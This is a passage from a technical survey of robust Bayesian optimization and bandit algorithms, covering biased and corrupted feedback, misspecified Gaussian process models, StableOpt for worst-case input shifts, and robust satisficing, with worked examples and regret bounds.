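$$\frac{\big((1-p)\,\delta_t+p\,\hat\Delta(z)\big)^2}{p\,I(z)}.$$
4. With probability $p$ it compares $\hat x$ with $z$. Otherwise it uses $\hat x$ and learns nothing.

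As $\hat x$ becomes more certain, $\delta_t$ shrinks and the learner compares less often. For fixed $B$ and $\delta$, the regret is of order

$$(C_{\max}+\sigma)\,\gamma_T\sqrt T\quad\text{or}\quad(D_{\max}+\sigma)\,\gamma_T\sqrt T$$

with the one-point and the two-point scheme respectively. The bias thus acts like additional noise. If $\sigma=0.5$ and $C_{\max}=1$, the first factor rises from 0.5 to 1.5, whatever the horizon, while the total corruption can be as large as $T$. The one-point fluctuations also include the values of $f$ itself, which the paper's noise formula leaves out. Replacing $C_{\max}$ with $C_{\max}+B$ corrects this without changing the growth rate. The learner has to know $C_{\max}$ or $D_{\max}$ in advance.

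### Tests with drifting and recalibrated readings

The first experiments used linear rewards with 20 random options in four dimensions. Without bias, standard UCB had the lowest regret, and both comparison schemes had slightly higher regret. Under a drift of $-0.1t$, only the two-point scheme had sublinear regret, as the theory predicts for unbounded bias.

In another test, the bias in each round was the negative of the previous reading, and the two-point scheme clearly did best. This adversary violates the scheme's assumption, because the second bias in a pair depends on the first reading. But the measured difference, averaged over the two orders, is 1.5 times the true one, so the inputs are still ranked correctly.

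Kirschner and Krause also ran GP-UCB and their own methods on the two-dimensional camelback function, with 900 candidate inputs. One test simulated a detector that recalibrates whenever the average of its last ten readings leaves the range from $-0.1$ to $0.1$. GP-UCB did as well as the two-point scheme and better than the one-point scheme. When the bias was $\sin(0.2t)-0.1t$, GP-UCB and the one-point scheme had linear regret, while the two-point scheme was unaffected. A standard optimizer can thus tolerate some shared biases, but not a steady downward drift, which makes its most recent queries look worse.

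### Sharper results for linear rewards

For linear rewards, the learner can cancel the shift without choosing pairs. It draws an option at random, subtracts the mean feature vector under its sampling distribution from the option's features, and regresses the readings on these centred features. The centred features have mean zero and the shift does not depend on the draw, so their product also has mean zero. With two equally likely options, this is the one-point scheme.

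In *Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits*, Kim, Kim and Oh (2025) choose the distribution to keep the estimation error small for every option. With $K$ options in $d$ dimensions and shifts of at most 1, they obtain regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, up to further logarithms, which matches the best possible rate without any shift.

Shifts can still make it much harder to identify the best option with confidence. In *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits*, Kim (2026) proves that, up to logarithmic factors and an additive term of order $d^2$, the worst-case number of readings needed is the same as in an unshifted problem where each option's features are replaced by their difference from those of a reference option. Suppose two options have a single feature, equal to 1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, and the reward is an unknown weight times this feature.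 Without shifts, the learner can find the sign of the weight, and hence the better option, from readings of the first option alone. When shifts are present, only the difference between the two options is informative, and it is a tenth the size of the first option's reward, so the learner needs about 100 times as many readings. One of Kim's test problems uses a dataset of joke ratings, in which some people rate every joke high and others rate every joke low.

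### A bias tied to the input

Suppose the sensor reads A too low by 0.3 and reads B correctly. A appears to be worth 0.7 and B 0.8, so a comparison gives $-0.1$ on average, and more comparisons only make the learner more certain that B is better. Its regret is 0.2 per round. No algorithm can correct this from the readings alone, because an unbiased sensor would give the same readings if A were worth 0.7.

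Over 1,000 rounds, this bias adds up to at most 300. The drift in the earlier example adds up to about 150,000, but the two-point scheme still finds the better input. So for errors that never stop, total size matters less than whether they vary with the input.

*The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022) assumes that evaluations are systematically biased against one group of actions. An ordinary linear bandit algorithm has linear regret if the best action belongs to that group and the action with the best evaluations belongs to the other. Collecting comparisons directly does not solve the problem if the person making them is biased. *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits* addresses this setting.

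A small input-dependent bias does limited damage. If the average reading at every input is within $\zeta$ of the true value, two uncorrelated inputs can swap ranks only if their true values differ by at most $2\zeta$. With errors of at most 0.09, A's average reading would still be at least 0.91 and B's at most 0.89. When inputs are correlated, however, the model combines errors from many inputs, and its predictions can be off by more than $\zeta$.

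### When the model is wrong by a fixed amount

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, analyse this combined effect. Their readings are unbiased, but the model's assumption about $f$ is slightly false. The function need not satisfy the norm bound itself, as long as some function $g$ with $\lVert g\rVert_k\le B$ satisfies

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le\zeta\quad\text{for all }x.$$

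To a learner who models $g$, each reading contains an error $c_t=f(x_t)-g(x_t)$ that depends on the input. Treating these errors as a corruption budget would give $C=\zeta T$, but this overstates the damage. The proof of the RGP-UCB lemma uses the length of the corruption vector, $\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}$. An adversary with budget $C$ can make this length equal to $C$ by falsifying a single reading. But $t$ errors of at most $\zeta$ give a length of at most $\zeta\sqrt t$, even though they can add up to $\zeta t$. The same proof therefore gives

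$$|\tilde\mu_t(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\frac{\zeta\sqrt t}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\sigma_t(x),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the posterior mean that readings of $g$ would have produced.

The algorithm EC-GP-UCB adds this factor to the GP-UCB multiplier. Following the earlier regret proof, and adding $2\zeta$ per round to convert regret on $g$ into regret on $f$, one obtains for $\lambda\ge1$

$$R_T\le4\beta_T\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma_T}+4\zeta T\sqrt{\gamma_T}+2\zeta T.$$

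The misspecification terms grow linearly with $T$. With $\zeta=0.01$, $T=10{,}000$ and $\gamma_T=5$, they total about 1,100, or 0.11 per round. Setting $C=\zeta T=100$ in the RGP-UCB bound would give a corruption term of about 89,000, which makes the bound useless for a function with values between $-1$ and 1, because its total regret can't exceed 20,000.

Linear bandits show the same contrast between steady and concentrated errors. The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues compares algorithms whose error term is $\sqrt d\,\sqrt{T\sum_t c_t^2}$ with others whose term is $dC$. For $d=25$ and an error of 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, the first term is 500 and the second is 2,500. If there is instead a single error of 10 over the same number of rounds, the first is 5,000 and the second is 250.

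EC-GP-UCB requires the value of $\zeta$. A second algorithm by Bogunovic and Krause, phased GP uncertainty sampling, does not, and its misspecification term is of the same order up to logarithms. Like RGP-PE, it eliminates inputs in phases. It may discard the best input because its confidence bounds don't account for $\zeta$. But it does so only if another input looks better, and the prediction errors due to $\zeta$ are of order $\zeta\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, so the surviving input is worse by at most about this amount.

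### Why some linear loss is unavoidable

The norm bound rules out narrow spikes in $f$, but allowing an error of $\zeta$ makes small ones possible again. Let $g$ be zero everywhere, and let $f$ equal $\zeta$ at one randomly chosen input and $-\zeta$ at all others. On a continuous domain, a finite number of queries almost surely misses the special input, so every query has regret $2\zeta$. This happens even without noise or an adversary, and even if the queries are randomized. Bogunovic and Krause use a similar hidden spike to prove that regret of order $\zeta T$ is unavoidable.

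The extra factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ in the upper bound, which this argument does not explain, comes from extrapolation. Take a linear model with 25 orthogonal options of length 1, let $g$ be zero, and suppose the observed value of each option is 0.01. The estimated weight of every feature is then 0.01. The option $(1,\dots,1)/5$, which also has length 1, has a predicted value of $25\times0.01/5=0.05$, five times the largest observation error. In $d$ dimensions the factor is $\sqrt d$, and for the worst sets of options no linear algorithm can avoid it.

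For Matérn kernels, the learner can avoid this amplification by extrapolating only short distances. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) divides the domain into cubes and fits a separate GP in each. In every round, the learner queries the input with the highest upper bound across all cubes. Once a cube of side $h$ has received $h^{-2\nu}$ queries, the learner splits it into $2^d$ smaller ones. For $\nu=5/2$, a cube of side $1/2$ splits after 32 queries and one of side $1/4$ after 1,024.

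This schedule works because a Matérn function varies little within a small cube. The $h^{-2\nu}$ readings there provide only a roughly constant amount of information, so the local counterpart of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ stays small. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+\zeta T.$$

For $\nu=5/2$ in two dimensions, the old misspecification term was larger by a factor of order $T^{1/7}$, about 3.7 at $T=10{,}000$. The improvement is greatest for rough functions in many dimensions, where $\gamma_T$ grows almost linearly and the old bound is informative only for $\zeta$ below about $1/\sqrt T$. The new algorithm still requires known values of $\zeta$ and $B$.

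### Errors that vanish at the maximum

An input-dependent error need not cause linear regret if it is small where it matters. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, assume that a linear function $g$ satisfies

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le q\,\big(f(x^*)-f(x)\big)$$

for some $q<1$. The linear model may be badly wrong about poor options, but it must be exact at the best one. It then has the same maximizer and the same maximum as $f$.

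Summing this inequality over the queries shows that the total error the learner encounters is at most $qR_T$, so a learner with low regret encounters little error. If a corruption-robust algorithm has regret of at most $d\sqrt T+dC$, ignoring constants and logarithms, substituting $C=qR_T$ gives

$$R_T\le d\sqrt T+dq\,R_T,$$

and hence $R_T\le2d\sqrt T$ whenever $q\le1/(2d)$. The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues turns this idea into a general reduction, which also covers reinforcement learning. Its 2025 counterpart shows that a phased elimination algorithm tolerates a larger $q$, up to order $1/\sqrt d$, and still has regret of order $\sqrt T$ in the number of rounds.

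The condition is stricter than necessary because it limits errors in both directions. In the two-input example, a reading of B that is 0.3 too low violates the condition because the error exceeds the gap of 0.2. But this error makes A look better relative to B, and a learner that settles on A no longer encounters it.

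## Choosing inputs that stay good under worst-case perturbation

A search with uncorrupted observations can still end in a bad choice if nobody can reproduce the recommended input exactly. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cake recipe that professionals develop with accurate measurements and consistent equipment, and that people at home then follow with approximate tablespoons and uneven ovens. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) considers robustness to such deviations in biological manufacturing, because operators rarely implement a recommended setting exactly.

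As in the first section, the learner controls every query and gets uncorrupted observations, and the adversary shifts only the final recommendation, by at most a known distance $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is unknown or the adversary shifts every query, the learner needs a different algorithm.

### A seven-point example

Let $g_\varepsilon(x)$ be the worst value the adversary can reach from $x$. The max-min objective is to maximize $g_\varepsilon$, and the $\varepsilon$-regret defined earlier becomes $r_\varepsilon(x)=g_\varepsilon(x^*_\varepsilon)-g_\varepsilon(x)$.

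Suppose the domain has seven inputs in a row, and the adversary can move the recommendation by one step in either direction.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst value within one step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| $\varepsilon$-regret | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Input 2 has the highest value, 5, but one step in either direction reduces it to 0. Input 5 keeps its value of 3 after a step in either direction. Inputs 4 and 6 also have the value 3, but each has a neighbour with a lower value, so a learner that knew only each candidate's own value could not distinguish input 5 from the other two.

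The best input depends on $\varepsilon$. If the adversary can shift the input by two steps, the value at input 5 can fall to 0, and the best choices are inputs 6 and 7, which guarantee a value of only 1. Overestimating $\varepsilon$ therefore makes the learner give up value for protection it doesn't need.

### How StableOpt chooses a query

The 2018 paper by Bogunovic and colleagues solves this problem with an algorithm called StableOpt. Write $\text{ucb}_{t-1}$ and $\text{lcb}_{t-1}$ for the usual upper and lower confidence bounds before round $t$. Each round has three steps:

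1. The learner picks the candidate with the best worst-case upper bound:
$$\tilde x_t\in\arg\max_{x\in D}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\text{ucb}_{t-1}(x+\delta).$$
2. Among the inputs that the adversary could reach from $\tilde x_t$, it finds the one with the lowest lower bound:
$$\delta_t\in\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\text{lcb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta).$$
3. It queries $\tilde x_t+\delta_t$ and updates the GP.

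The learner chooses a candidate optimistically, then takes a pessimistic view of what the adversary could do to it. To test the candidate, the learner itself chooses the shift $\delta_t$ that it estimates could hurt the candidate most.

Suppose that partway through a search of the seven inputs, the learner has these bounds:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
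| Upper bound | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Lowest upper bound within one step | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

GP-UCB would query input 2, which has the highest upper bound. StableOpt picks input 5 as its candidate because the last row is highest there. The adversary could move input 5 to input 4 or 6, or leave it in place. Of inputs 4, 5 and 6, input 6 has the lowest lower bound, so StableOpt queries it.

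If the reading narrows the bounds at input 6 to 2.5 and 3.5 and doesn't affect the other inputs, the candidate is still input 5, and the next query is input 4. If the bounds at input 4 narrow in the same way, input 5's guaranteed value after a shift rises from 0 to 2, and the weakest remaining point is input 5 itself.

A simpler rule would query the candidate instead of its weakest neighbour. In this example, it would keep querying input 5 and never test whether inputs 4 and 6 are safe. The upper bound at input 5 cannot fall below the true value of 3, so no other candidate would rank above it. A smooth kernel makes this failure less severe because it correlates neighbouring inputs, but the experiments below show that the failure still matters.

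### Bounding the ε-regret

The regret proof for GP-UCB needs only small changes. When the confidence bounds hold,

$$g_\varepsilon(x^*_\varepsilon)\ \le\ \min_\delta\text{ucb}_{t-1}(x^*_\varepsilon+\delta)\ \le\ \min_\delta\text{ucb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta)\ \le\ \text{ucb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta_t).$$

The first step holds because $f$ lies below its upper bound everywhere, the second because $\tilde x_t$ has the best worst-case upper bound, and the third because a minimum is at most the value at any particular shift. From the other side,

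$$g_\varepsilon(\tilde x_t)\ \ge\ \min_\delta\text{lcb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta)\ =\ \text{lcb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta_t),$$

because the learner chose $\delta_t$ to minimize the lower bound. Subtracting gives

$$r_\varepsilon(\tilde x_t)\le 2\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta_t).$$

The $\varepsilon$-regret of the candidate $\tilde x_t$ is at most the width of the confidence interval at the shifted input $\tilde x_t+\delta_t$, so StableOpt queries the shifted input. Querying $\tilde x_t$ instead would reduce the uncertainty there, but the regret bound would still depend on the uncertainty at $\tilde x_t+\delta_t$.

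The earlier limit on the sum of the standard deviations applies to any sequence of queried inputs. For $\lambda\ge1$, the average of the round-by-round bounds is therefore at most $4\beta_T\sqrt{\lambda\gamma_T/T}$. With $\lambda=1$, the learner can guarantee an $\varepsilon$-regret of at most $\eta$ once

$$T\ge\frac{16\,\beta_T^2\,\gamma_T}{\eta^2}.$$

For $\beta_T=3$, $\gamma_T=5$ and $\eta=0.5$, this gives 2,880 rounds, the same number the GP-UCB formula gave for ordinary simple regret. The theorem in the 2018 paper has $8/\ln(1+1/\lambda)$ in place of 16, which reduces the number to about 2,080.

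The formula for the number of queries does not include the shift size $\varepsilon$. A larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the best value that anyone can guarantee, but the learner does not need more queries to come within $\eta$ of it. The regret bound in each round involves only one of the infinitely many inputs that the adversary can reach from each candidate. The proof also requires only that the confidence bounds hold, so for corrupted readings with a known budget, the learner could run StableOpt with the widened bounds of RGP-UCB.

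### Which input to recommend

The learner recommends one of its candidates $\tilde x_t$ but queries the shifted inputs $\tilde x_t+\delta_t$, so it may never have evaluated the input it recommends. In the seven-point example, the first two candidates were both input 5, but the learner queried inputs 6 and 4.

The last candidate is not necessarily the best one, and the learner cannot observe the $\varepsilon$-regret of any of them. It can compute a guaranteed value for each, however, and the rule in the theorem recommends the candidate from the round

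$$t^*=\arg\max_{t\le T}\ \text{lcb}_{t-1}(\tilde x_t+\delta_t).$$

The best achievable value $g_\varepsilon(x^*_\varepsilon)$ is the same in every round, so the candidate with the highest guaranteed value also has the smallest upper bound on its regret. That bound is at most the average bound, so the sample requirement above applies to the recommended input.

In their experiments, Bogunovic and colleagues instead compared all earlier candidates using the latest confidence bounds. They found this more suitable when the program re-estimates the kernel parameters during the search, because bounds from early rounds then come from a different model. The theorem still holds under this rule if the learner intersects each new confidence interval with the previous ones, so that the intervals never widen.

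### The cost of the inner search

StableOpt needs few evaluations of $f$ but a lot of computation between them. To score one candidate, the learner has to minimize the upper bound over the candidate's whole neighbourhood, and it must do this for every candidate it considers. One of the 2018 experiments uses a two-dimensional grid of 10,000 points. Each point has about 380 neighbours within the adversary's reach, so an exhaustive search checks nearly four million pairs per round. In six dimensions, a grid with the same number of points per axis would have $10^{12}$ points.

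On a continuous domain, Bogunovic and colleagues suggest solving the max-min problem approximately with a local search method for robust optimization of known functions. But the proof assumes that $\tilde x_t$ maximizes the worst-case upper bound and that $\delta_t$ minimizes the lower bound. If the search misses the true optimum in either step, the shortfall adds to the regret bound. Kinnunen and colleagues note that earlier robust methods work only in very low dimensions because of this max-min structure, and left StableOpt out of their six-dimensional tests.

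*Robust expected improvement for Bayesian optimization* (Christianson and Gramacy, 2023) limits the worst-case search to the neighbourhoods of inputs already queried. After $n$ queries, the method fits a GP as usual and uses it to predict the worst value near each queried input. It then fits a second GP to these $n$ worst-case values and uses it to choose the next query by a standard rule, expected improvement. Checking the corners of a box around each queried input worked well as the neighbourhood search. With 50 queries in two dimensions, this takes 200 predictions. The second GP approximates the worst-case function only crudely when $n$ is small. Finding the next query is also still difficult, because the expected-improvement surface can have more peaks than the original function.

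### Unknown parameters and groups

StableOpt also solves problems in which nobody shifts the input. Suppose that $f(x,\theta)$ depends on a design $x$ and on a parameter $\theta$ that the designer can set during testing but not afterwards. A robot's program could be $x$, for example, and the condition of the floor $\theta$. The goal is then

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{\theta}\ f(x,\theta).$$

The learner picks the $x_t$ whose lowest upper bound over all $\theta$ is highest, then the $\theta_t$ with the lowest lower bound for that $x_t$, and evaluates the pair. In another application, $\theta$ is the type of data, and the goal is to find one set of hyperparameters that works for every type.

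This version does not need a new proof, because the distance in StableOpt can be any function of two inputs. Bogunovic and colleagues treat the pair $(x,\theta)$ as a single input, define the distance as $\lVert x-x'\rVert$, and set $\varepsilon=0$. The adversary can then change $\theta$ freely but not $x$, because only changes in $x$ count toward the distance. If the designer has a rough estimate of $\theta$, a different choice of distance limits the adversary to values near that estimate.

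The learner has to explore more because the information gain $\gamma_T$ now covers pairs of designs and parameters. With an SE kernel over $d$ design coordinates and $p$ parameters, the exponent of $\log T$ in $\gamma_T$ rises from $d+1$ to $d+p+1$.

Optimizing for the worst case can be too cautious when the designer knows how likely each $\theta$ is. *Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2021) instead maximizes a low quantile of $f(x,\theta)$, such as the value that the design exceeds 90% of the time. As the permitted failure probability goes to zero, the quantile approaches the worst case, and the paper's algorithm makes the same query as StableOpt.

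Another variant divides the inputs into groups and looks for the group whose worst member is best. The distance is 0 within a group and 1 between groups, again with $\varepsilon=0$. The learner picks the group whose lowest upper bound is highest, then queries its member with the lowest lower bound.

*Max-Min Grouped Bandits* (Wang and Scarlett, 2021) studies this problem for independent arms, without a kernel, and allows groups to overlap. One of its examples is choosing between clusters of computers, where the slowest machine in a cluster determines how fast a job runs. The seven-point problem also has this form if each input's neighbourhood is a group, so that input 5 corresponds to the group of inputs 4, 5 and 6.

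The obvious method of finding each group's worst arm and then comparing these arms is wasteful, as Wang and Scarlett show with an example. The arms of one group have mean rewards between 0.8 and 1. The arms of the other group have means of at most 0.1, and the two worst of them have means of 0.01 and 0.00999. Telling these two apart takes on the order of $1/(0.00001)^2=10^{10}$ pulls. But a few pulls of every arm are enough to show that the first group is better, so there is no need to identify the worst arm in the second.

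Their elimination algorithm therefore stops pulling an arm once it cannot be the worst arm in any group still in contention. The number of pulls the algorithm needs depends on the gaps between arms and between groups. Wang and Scarlett give only a worst-case guarantee for the grouped version of StableOpt because they could not prove a gap-dependent bound for it.

### Hiding a valley

The 2018 paper also proves a lower bound on the number of queries. In the standard problem, the hardest functions are almost flat, with one narrow peak in an unknown place. These functions don't work here because the adversary can move any recommendation near the peak back to the flat part, so all inputs are about equally bad. Bogunovic and colleagues instead use functions that are close to zero except for a narrow valley of depth $2\eta$ in an unknown place. Every input within $\varepsilon$ of the bottom is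 then a bad recommendation, because the adversary can shift it there.

To avoid this region, the learner has to find the valley. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, telling a valley of depth $2\eta$ from zero takes on the order of $\sigma^2/\eta^2$ readings inside it. With $M$ possible places for the valley, the total is of order

$$\frac{M\sigma^2}{\eta^2}.$$

The norm bound $B$ limits $M$, as with the hidden peaks in the lower bound for corrupted readings. $M$ is of order $(\log(B/\eta))^{d/2}$ for the SE kernel and $(B/\eta)^{d/\nu}$ for the Matérn kernel.

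Cai and Scarlett pointed out a weakness in the valley argument in 2021. The bad region is only a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. In the unit square with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it covers at most about 3% of the area, so a learner that recommended a random input without making any queries would succeed at least about 97% of the time. In five dimensions with the same $\varepsilon$, the region covers at most about 0.005% of the volume. The 2018 bound therefore applies only to learners that must succeed with probability very close to one.

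Cai and Scarlett built a set of functions for which a random recommendation usually fails. In one dimension, an idealized version works as follows:

1. The function equals $-2\eta$ everywhere except on an interval of width $3\varepsilon$, where it is 0.
2. In the middle third of this interval, no shift can reach the low part, so the worst case is 0. From any other input, the adversary can reach $-2\eta$. The learner should therefore recommend an input in the middle third.
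3. Now add a narrow spike down to $-4\eta$ somewhere in the middle third. This third is only $\varepsilon$ wide, so the adversary can reach the spike from every input in it. The learner should now recommend an input far from the spike, where the worst case is $-2\eta$.

The right answer depends on whether there is a spike, and the learner can find out only by taking readings at each of its $M$ possible positions. For a failure probability of at most $\delta$, the proof for the Matérn kernel gives

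$$T\ge\frac{M\sigma^2}{32\,\eta^2}\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

With $M=100$, $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 660 queries. The growth rates in $\eta$ are the same as in 2018, but they now hold for any required success probability above $2/3$, with an additional factor of $\ln(1/\delta)$. Cai and Scarlett also remark that the bound covers success probabilities as low as 0.01. Their proof does not support this, and no proof using their construction could, because a learner could toss a coin to choose between the middle third and a distant input and be right half the time without any queries.

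### Closing the gap with batches

For the SE kernel, StableOpt's sample requirement differs from the lower bound only in the power of $\log(1/\eta)$. The gap is much larger for the Matérn kernel. With $\nu=5/2$ in two dimensions, halving the target $\eta$ multiplies the lower bound by about 7 and StableOpt's requirement by about 25. As in the standard problem, the cause is the extra $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ in the GP-UCB multiplier.

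Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, remove this factor with an algorithm called robust-BPE, which plans its queries in batches. It keeps a set of candidates, which at first contains every input, and each batch proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm collects the remaining candidates and all inputs that the adversary could reach from them.
2. It plans the batch much as RGP-PE does, by repeatedly adding the most uncertain input in this collection.
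3. It carries out all the queries, then discards every candidate whose worst-case upper bound is below the best worst-case lower bound.

The queries in a batch do not depend on that batch's readings, so the smaller multiplier from the analysis of RGP-PE is enough. In the seven-point example, the algorithm would discard input 4 as a candidate once the guaranteed value of input 5 exceeded 2. It would still query input 4, because the adversary could shift a recommendation of input 5 to input 4.

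The table shows how fast the $\varepsilon$-regret of the recommendation shrinks, without constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Kernel | StableOpt | Robust-BPE | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE | $(\log T)^{d+1}/\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt{(\log T)^{d+1}/T}$ | $\sqrt{(\log T)^{d/2}/T}$ |
| Matérn | $T^{-(2\nu-d)/(4\nu+2d)}$ | $T^{-\nu/(2\nu+d)}$ | $T^{-\nu/(2\nu+d)}$ |

Robust-BPE matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for both kernels. These rates are also the best possible for ordinary simple regret, so requiring the recommended input to stay good when shifted does not change how fast the learner can improve, as long as $\varepsilon$ is fixed. By contrast, a large enough budget for corrupting outputs does worsen the rate.

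The batches grow quickly, so the algorithm needs few of them. For $T=10{,}000$, one permitted schedule for this Matérn example has five batches of 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,624 and 113 queries. Having a few large batches suits laboratories that can run many experiments in parallel. Ma and colleagues did not test whether robust-BPE also beats StableOpt in short searches. At a few hundred evaluations, robust-BPE's large early batches could be a disadvantage.

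### Tests on a polynomial, a robot, films and a lake

Bogunovic and colleagues compared StableOpt with GP-UCB and with three methods that each use only part of StableOpt. Maximin-GP-UCB picks candidates as StableOpt does but queries the candidate itself. Stable-GP-UCB queries like GP-UCB and uses StableOpt's rule only for the final recommendation. Stable-GP-Random queries at random and uses the same rule for its recommendation. All methods that use confidence bounds had a fixed multiplier of 2, much smaller than the theory prescribes.

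The first test function was a polynomial in two variables, with shifts of up to 0.5.

| Input | Value | Worst value within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum, (2.82, 4.0) | 20.82 | −22.34 |
| Robust optimum, (−0.195, 0.284) | at least −4.33 | −4.33 |

The ordinary maximum has an $\varepsilon$-regret of 18.01. Over 100 repetitions of 100 rounds each, StableOpt had clearly lower $\varepsilon$-regret than the other methods, which in later rounds recommended inputs close to the ordinary maximum. A robust recommendation rule was therefore not enough without readings from the inputs that determine the worst case. All the methods had some help from kernel parameters that the experimenters had fitted in advance to 500 points of the true function with values above −15.

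The second test used the unknown-parameter variant on the robot-pushing task described earlier. The goal was to find one push that worked for two possible target locations, scored by the lower of the two values. StableOpt did noticeably better than the other methods on average over 30 random pairs of targets, except in some very early rounds.

The third test used MovieLens-100K, a dataset of film ratings by 943 users. Bogunovic and colleagues divided its 1,682 films into 80 groups and looked for the group whose lowest-rated film had the highest rating for a given user. In each round, the algorithm chose one film and received the user's rating, which the experimenters computed from a model fitted to the dataset. Across 500 test users, only StableOpt found the best group.

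In this test, Maximin-GP-UCB chose groups by the same rule as StableOpt and differed only in which film it queried. It picked the film with the lowest upper bound, while StableOpt picked the one with the lowest lower bound. Suppose a group has two films, one with a predicted rating between 3 and 3.5 and one with a predicted rating between 1 and 4. Maximin-GP-UCB queries the first film, which is already known to be fairly good. StableOpt queries the second, which could be bad enough to ruin the recommendation.

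Another test used chlorophyll measurements from Lake Zürich, with the goal of finding a rectangular region where the concentration was high throughout. Stable-GP-UCB had the lowest $\varepsilon$-regret in the early rounds, but only StableOpt recommended a near-optimal region in the later ones. Looking for high values first can therefore be the better strategy when there are very few evaluations.

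In a more recent comparison, Kinnunen and colleagues ran StableOpt on a two-dimensional function with several peaks, and it chose the widest one. This was the wrong choice by their measure, which is how far an input can shift before its value falls below a required threshold. They also drew the shifts at random from a ball around the candidate instead of querying the neighbour with the lowest lower bound, so their results do not test the query rule that StableOpt's guarantee depends on.

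## Input perturbations of unknown size or known distribution

StableOpt needs the shift size $\varepsilon$ in advance. If the assumed size is too small, larger shifts can make the recommended point perform badly. If it is too large, StableOpt selects a point with a lower value than necessary, as in the seven-point example.

Designers often know what result they need better than they know how large the input perturbations will be. In other cases they know roughly how the perturbations are distributed, and optimizing for the worst case is then more cautious than necessary.

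### Setting a required value

*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) replaces $\varepsilon$ with a threshold $\tau$, the lowest value the user would accept. The goal is to find an input whose value stays above $\tau$, or close to it, under shifts of any size. The paper calls this robust satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough outcome.

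They measure the robustness of an input $x$ with $f(x)\ge\tau$ in two ways. Its critical radius $\varepsilon_\tau(x)$ is the largest distance it can move, in any direction, without the value dropping below $\tau$. Its fragility $\kappa_\tau(x)$ is the smallest $k\ge0$ for which

$$f(x')\ \ge\ \tau-k\,d(x,x')\quad\text{for all }x',$$

where $d$ is the distance. A low fragility means that the guaranteed value falls slowly as the shift grows. In the seven-point example, the best choices are as follows.

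| Threshold $\tau$ | Lowest fragility | Largest critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | input 7 (0.25) | input 7 (3 steps) |
| 1.5 | input 6 (0.5) | input 5 (1 step) |
| 3 | input 5 (1.5) | input 5 (1 step) |
| 5 | input 2 (5) | input 2 (0 steps) |

The two measures disagree at $\tau=1.5$. Input 5 keeps a value of 3 after one step but can fall to 0 after two. Input 6 can miss the threshold by 0.5 after one step but gets no worse after two. Saday and colleagues also define a family of measures between these two by replacing $k\,d(x,x')$ with its $p$-th power. With $p=2$, the best input at $\tau=1.5$ is already input 5, and as $p$ grows, the choice approaches the input with the largest critical radius.

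Using a threshold $\tau$ still requires the user to choose a level of caution. If $f$ is continuous and drops below $\tau$ somewhere, the input with the largest critical radius is also a max-min solution for $\varepsilon$ equal to that radius. Otherwise, another input would guarantee more than $\tau$ within that distance and so have a larger critical radius. The user therefore chooses from the same set of solutions by setting a required performance level instead of $\varepsilon$, and the algorithm finds the matching $\varepsilon$ from the data.

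### An adversary who shifts every query

The attack is also harsher than the one StableOpt is designed for. In every round, the learner picks $\tilde x_t$, the adversary moves it by up to an unknown distance $\varepsilon_t$, and the learner observes the shifted input $x_t$ and a noisy value of $f(x_t)$.

Under this attack no algorithm can be sure of learning where the maximum is. Saday and colleagues give an example with two arms, worth 0 and 1. An adversary strong enough to turn every choice into the first arm leaves the learner with no readings of the second, so the data would be the same if the second arm were worth $-1$. They therefore measure failure against the threshold instead of the maximum, in two ways:

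$$R_T^{\text{len}}=\sum_{t=1}^T\max\{0,\ \tau-f(x_t)\},\qquad R_T^{\text{rs}}=\sum_{t=1}^T\max\{0,\ \tau-\kappa_\tau\varepsilon_t-f(x_t)\}.$$

The first, lenient regret, counts every shortfall below $\tau$. The second, robust satisficing regret, counts only the shortfall beyond what might occur even at the least fragile input, whose fragility is $\kappa_\tau$. In the seven-point example, with $\tau=3$ and a shift of one step, it counts only values below 1.5.

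The algorithms compute optimistic values of fragility and critical radius by treating the upper confidence bound as the true function. AdveRS-1 chooses the input with the lowest optimistic fragility, and AdveRS-2 chooses the one with the largest optimistic critical radius. In the proof for AdveRS-2, $\varepsilon_\tau$ is the largest true critical radius of any input.

1. The upper bound lies above $f$, so the optimistic radius of the chosen input is at least $\varepsilon_\tau$.
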